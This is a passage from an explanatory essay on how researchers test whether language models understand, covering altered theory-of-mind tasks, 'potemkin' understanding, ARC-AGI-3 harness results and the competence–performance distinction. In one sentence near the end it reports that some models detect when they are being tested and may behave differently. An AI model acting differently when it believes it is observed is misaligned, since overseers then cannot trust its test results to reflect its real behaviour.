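This could mean that models came to understand trophies and suitcases, or that the test was easier to pass without understanding than Levesque had hoped. Both seem partly true. Paul Trichelair and colleagues had found in 2018 that some of the original schemas could be solved by word association alone. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove trees, so a program can answer correctly just by associating those words. But most of the schemas were not like this, and a program that relied only on such associations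 could not have scored 90%.

### Altered problems

A questioner can also take a familiar problem and change a detail that matters. Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. In one, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A child who understands beliefs will expect this person to think it contains chocolate. Models had almost certainly read many versions of this task, so a right answer could come from memory.

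The psychologist Tomer Ullman therefore made the bag transparent. Keller and Eisenmann describe how GPT-3.5 often passed the original version but still claimed in altered versions that the person had a false belief, much as the boy answers 5 whatever the angle is.

*Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (Michal Kosinski, 2024) built such alterations into its scoring. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. Each had a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass the task. Guessing between two answers each time would succeed about once in 256 attempts. GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 passed 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

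These figures are from 2023 models and should not be taken as limits on present ones. They show that altering a problem can reveal that a model passed the original mostly from memory, and that a model can also do well when the alterations matter. Published alterations eventually become training text, so questioners need to keep inventing new ones.

It is less clear what a failure on an altered problem shows. Keller and Eisenmann cite a 2025 study by Pi and colleagues, who found that many of the errors on Ullman's tasks came from missing knowledge about the world. The model had not worked out that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. When the researchers spelled this out, many of the errors disappeared, so in those cases the model had misunderstood the bag rather than failed to reason about beliefs.

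### Defining a concept and using it

People who can define a concept correctly can usually apply it, so teachers often ask for definitions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, tests whether models that can define a concept correctly can also apply it.

Mancoridis and colleagues start with exams. An exam can test understanding with only a few questions because people misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways. Someone who confuses a sonnet with a limerick, for example, will probably get the definition wrong as well. Suppose that *S* is a set of questions about a concept, and that every way people misunderstand the concept leads to at least one wrong answer in *S*. A person who gets all of *S* right then understands the concept. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a machine that misunderstands the concept in a way people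 never do. It could get all of *S* right and still misapply the concept, which they call a potemkin.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. Their potemkin rate, a measure of failure on which 0 is perfect, was 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example of the concept, and 0.40 both for producing examples and for editing them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not fit.

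A rate of 0.55 means about 27 wrong answers in a hundred, because a rate of 1 stands for guessing, which gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong. A model that is right 73% of the time has an unreliable grasp of a concept, but it does have some grasp.

The study also tested whether models were consistent with themselves. A model wrote something meant to be either an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. This test needs no answer key, because a model that contradicts itself must have been wrong at least once. On a similar scale, GPT-4o's inconsistency was 0.64, while that of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, was only 0.03. Inconsistency therefore varied greatly between models even then, and these results from 2025 are weak evidence about today's best models.

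The method also has weaknesses. Mancoridis and colleagues mostly assume that people who can define these concepts can use them. Many teachers would disagree, because some students who can recite a definition of irony still call rain on a wedding day ironic. Some of the tasks also require other skills. A person can know exactly what a sonnet is and be unable to write one, and a model that reads words as tokens has no direct access to how they sound. In an automated version of the test, models wrote the further questions and marked the answers, so a marking error could look like a failure to understand.

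Even so, comparing how well a model defines a concept with how well it uses it is a good way to test for imitation. Definitions are common in training text, but the application of a definition to a new case may not appear there at all. The study gives good reason to stop treating a model's definition of a concept as strong evidence that it understands the concept, whether or not people do much better.

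### Games without instructions

The tests so far all use language, which models have practised a great deal. Schank (1991) thought that a program showed real AI only if it changed by interacting with the user, and Schank and Owens wanted to see plans applied flexibly to new situations. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes close to what they had in mind.

It consists of small interactive environments, like simple video games, with no instructions. The player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is, and then reach it. The score depends on efficiency as well as success, so wasted moves lower it. People could solve all of the environments, but the best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out.

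Language models soon improved, so this was not a lasting limit. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, obtained with different software around the same model.

This software is called a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, which prepares the model's prompts, processes its answers, keeps track of the state of the task and calls other tools. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for like-for-like comparisons and does not tailor to any company's model. For the higher score, Astra ran with features that OpenAI had designed for managing context, the text available to a model at any moment. A long game can produce more text than a model handles well, so it matters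 what the system keeps, shortens or discards.

Should we say that Astra can solve nearly all of these games, or fewer? In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) points out that the same model can support very different systems, and recommends specifying the software and tools when describing a capability. This is sensible, but it leaves open which of these systems understands the games.

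If a student can solve long logic puzzles only with a notebook, we would normally credit her with the solutions when the notebook started out blank, because she wrote everything in it herself, but not when it already contained the answers. A harness that stores a model's notes in any kind of task is more like the blank notebook, while one that contained the rules of the games would be like the notebook with the answers. OpenAI's features seem closer to the blank notebook, since they manage context, but an outsider cannot easily tell how far their designers had games like these in mind.

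If the features are as general as they seem, the score of 99.9% is good evidence about the whole system and some evidence about the model, because a blank notebook can't solve problems by itself. The score of 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, although it also depends partly on software outside the model, the Standard harness. The lower score is also more relevant to a user who will never have the better harness.

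ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra had general intelligence. Still, the results are hard to explain as memorised answers, since the environments in the scored set are not public. Companies could have trained their models on similar games, which may partly explain the rapid rise in scores. If so, the models learned something general enough to work in games they had not seen, but it might not work outside games. Testing the models in a different sort of unfamiliar environment would help show whether it does.

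### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, what speakers know of their language, and performance, what they do with it on a particular occasion. Performance also depends on things such as memory and attention. Most people lose track of "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died", although it follows the same rule as "The rat that the cat bit died", which they understand easily. With time and a pencil they can work out the longer sentence too, because they know the rule and had only run out of memory.

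A single success or failure doesn't prove whether a system has a capacity. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been watching for small movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

A model's admirers can misuse this distinction to blame every failure on performance, and its critics can misuse it to dismiss every success as a trick. Either explanation should therefore come with a testable prediction. If a model failed because it ran out of memory, it should do better with notes. If it failed because it did not infer that people can see into transparent bags, it should do better when told that they can. If a success depends on a cue, it should disappear when the experimenter removes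 the cue, as Hans's success did.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, so their behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave when they do not detect a test.

People make mistakes that would seem like strong evidence against understanding if a machine made them. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know it was Noah. We don't conclude that they have only memorised the story, because they can answer correctly when we ask who built the ark. If a model overlooks that a bag is transparent in a test about beliefs, we should ask it similar follow-up questions before concluding that it doesn't understand what beliefs are.

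In the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards you must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, but only a small minority of people get it right. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox instead asked students to check a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each of the four cards showed either what a person was drinking or how old they were, and nearly three quarters of the students correctly checked the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old.

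The two puzzles have the same logical form. If a model solved only the version about beer, sceptics would call this proof that it relied on familiar content and did not understand the rule. They might be right, but much the same would then be true of the students. Perhaps the model and the students both understand such rules fairly well in situations they know, without having a general grasp of them.
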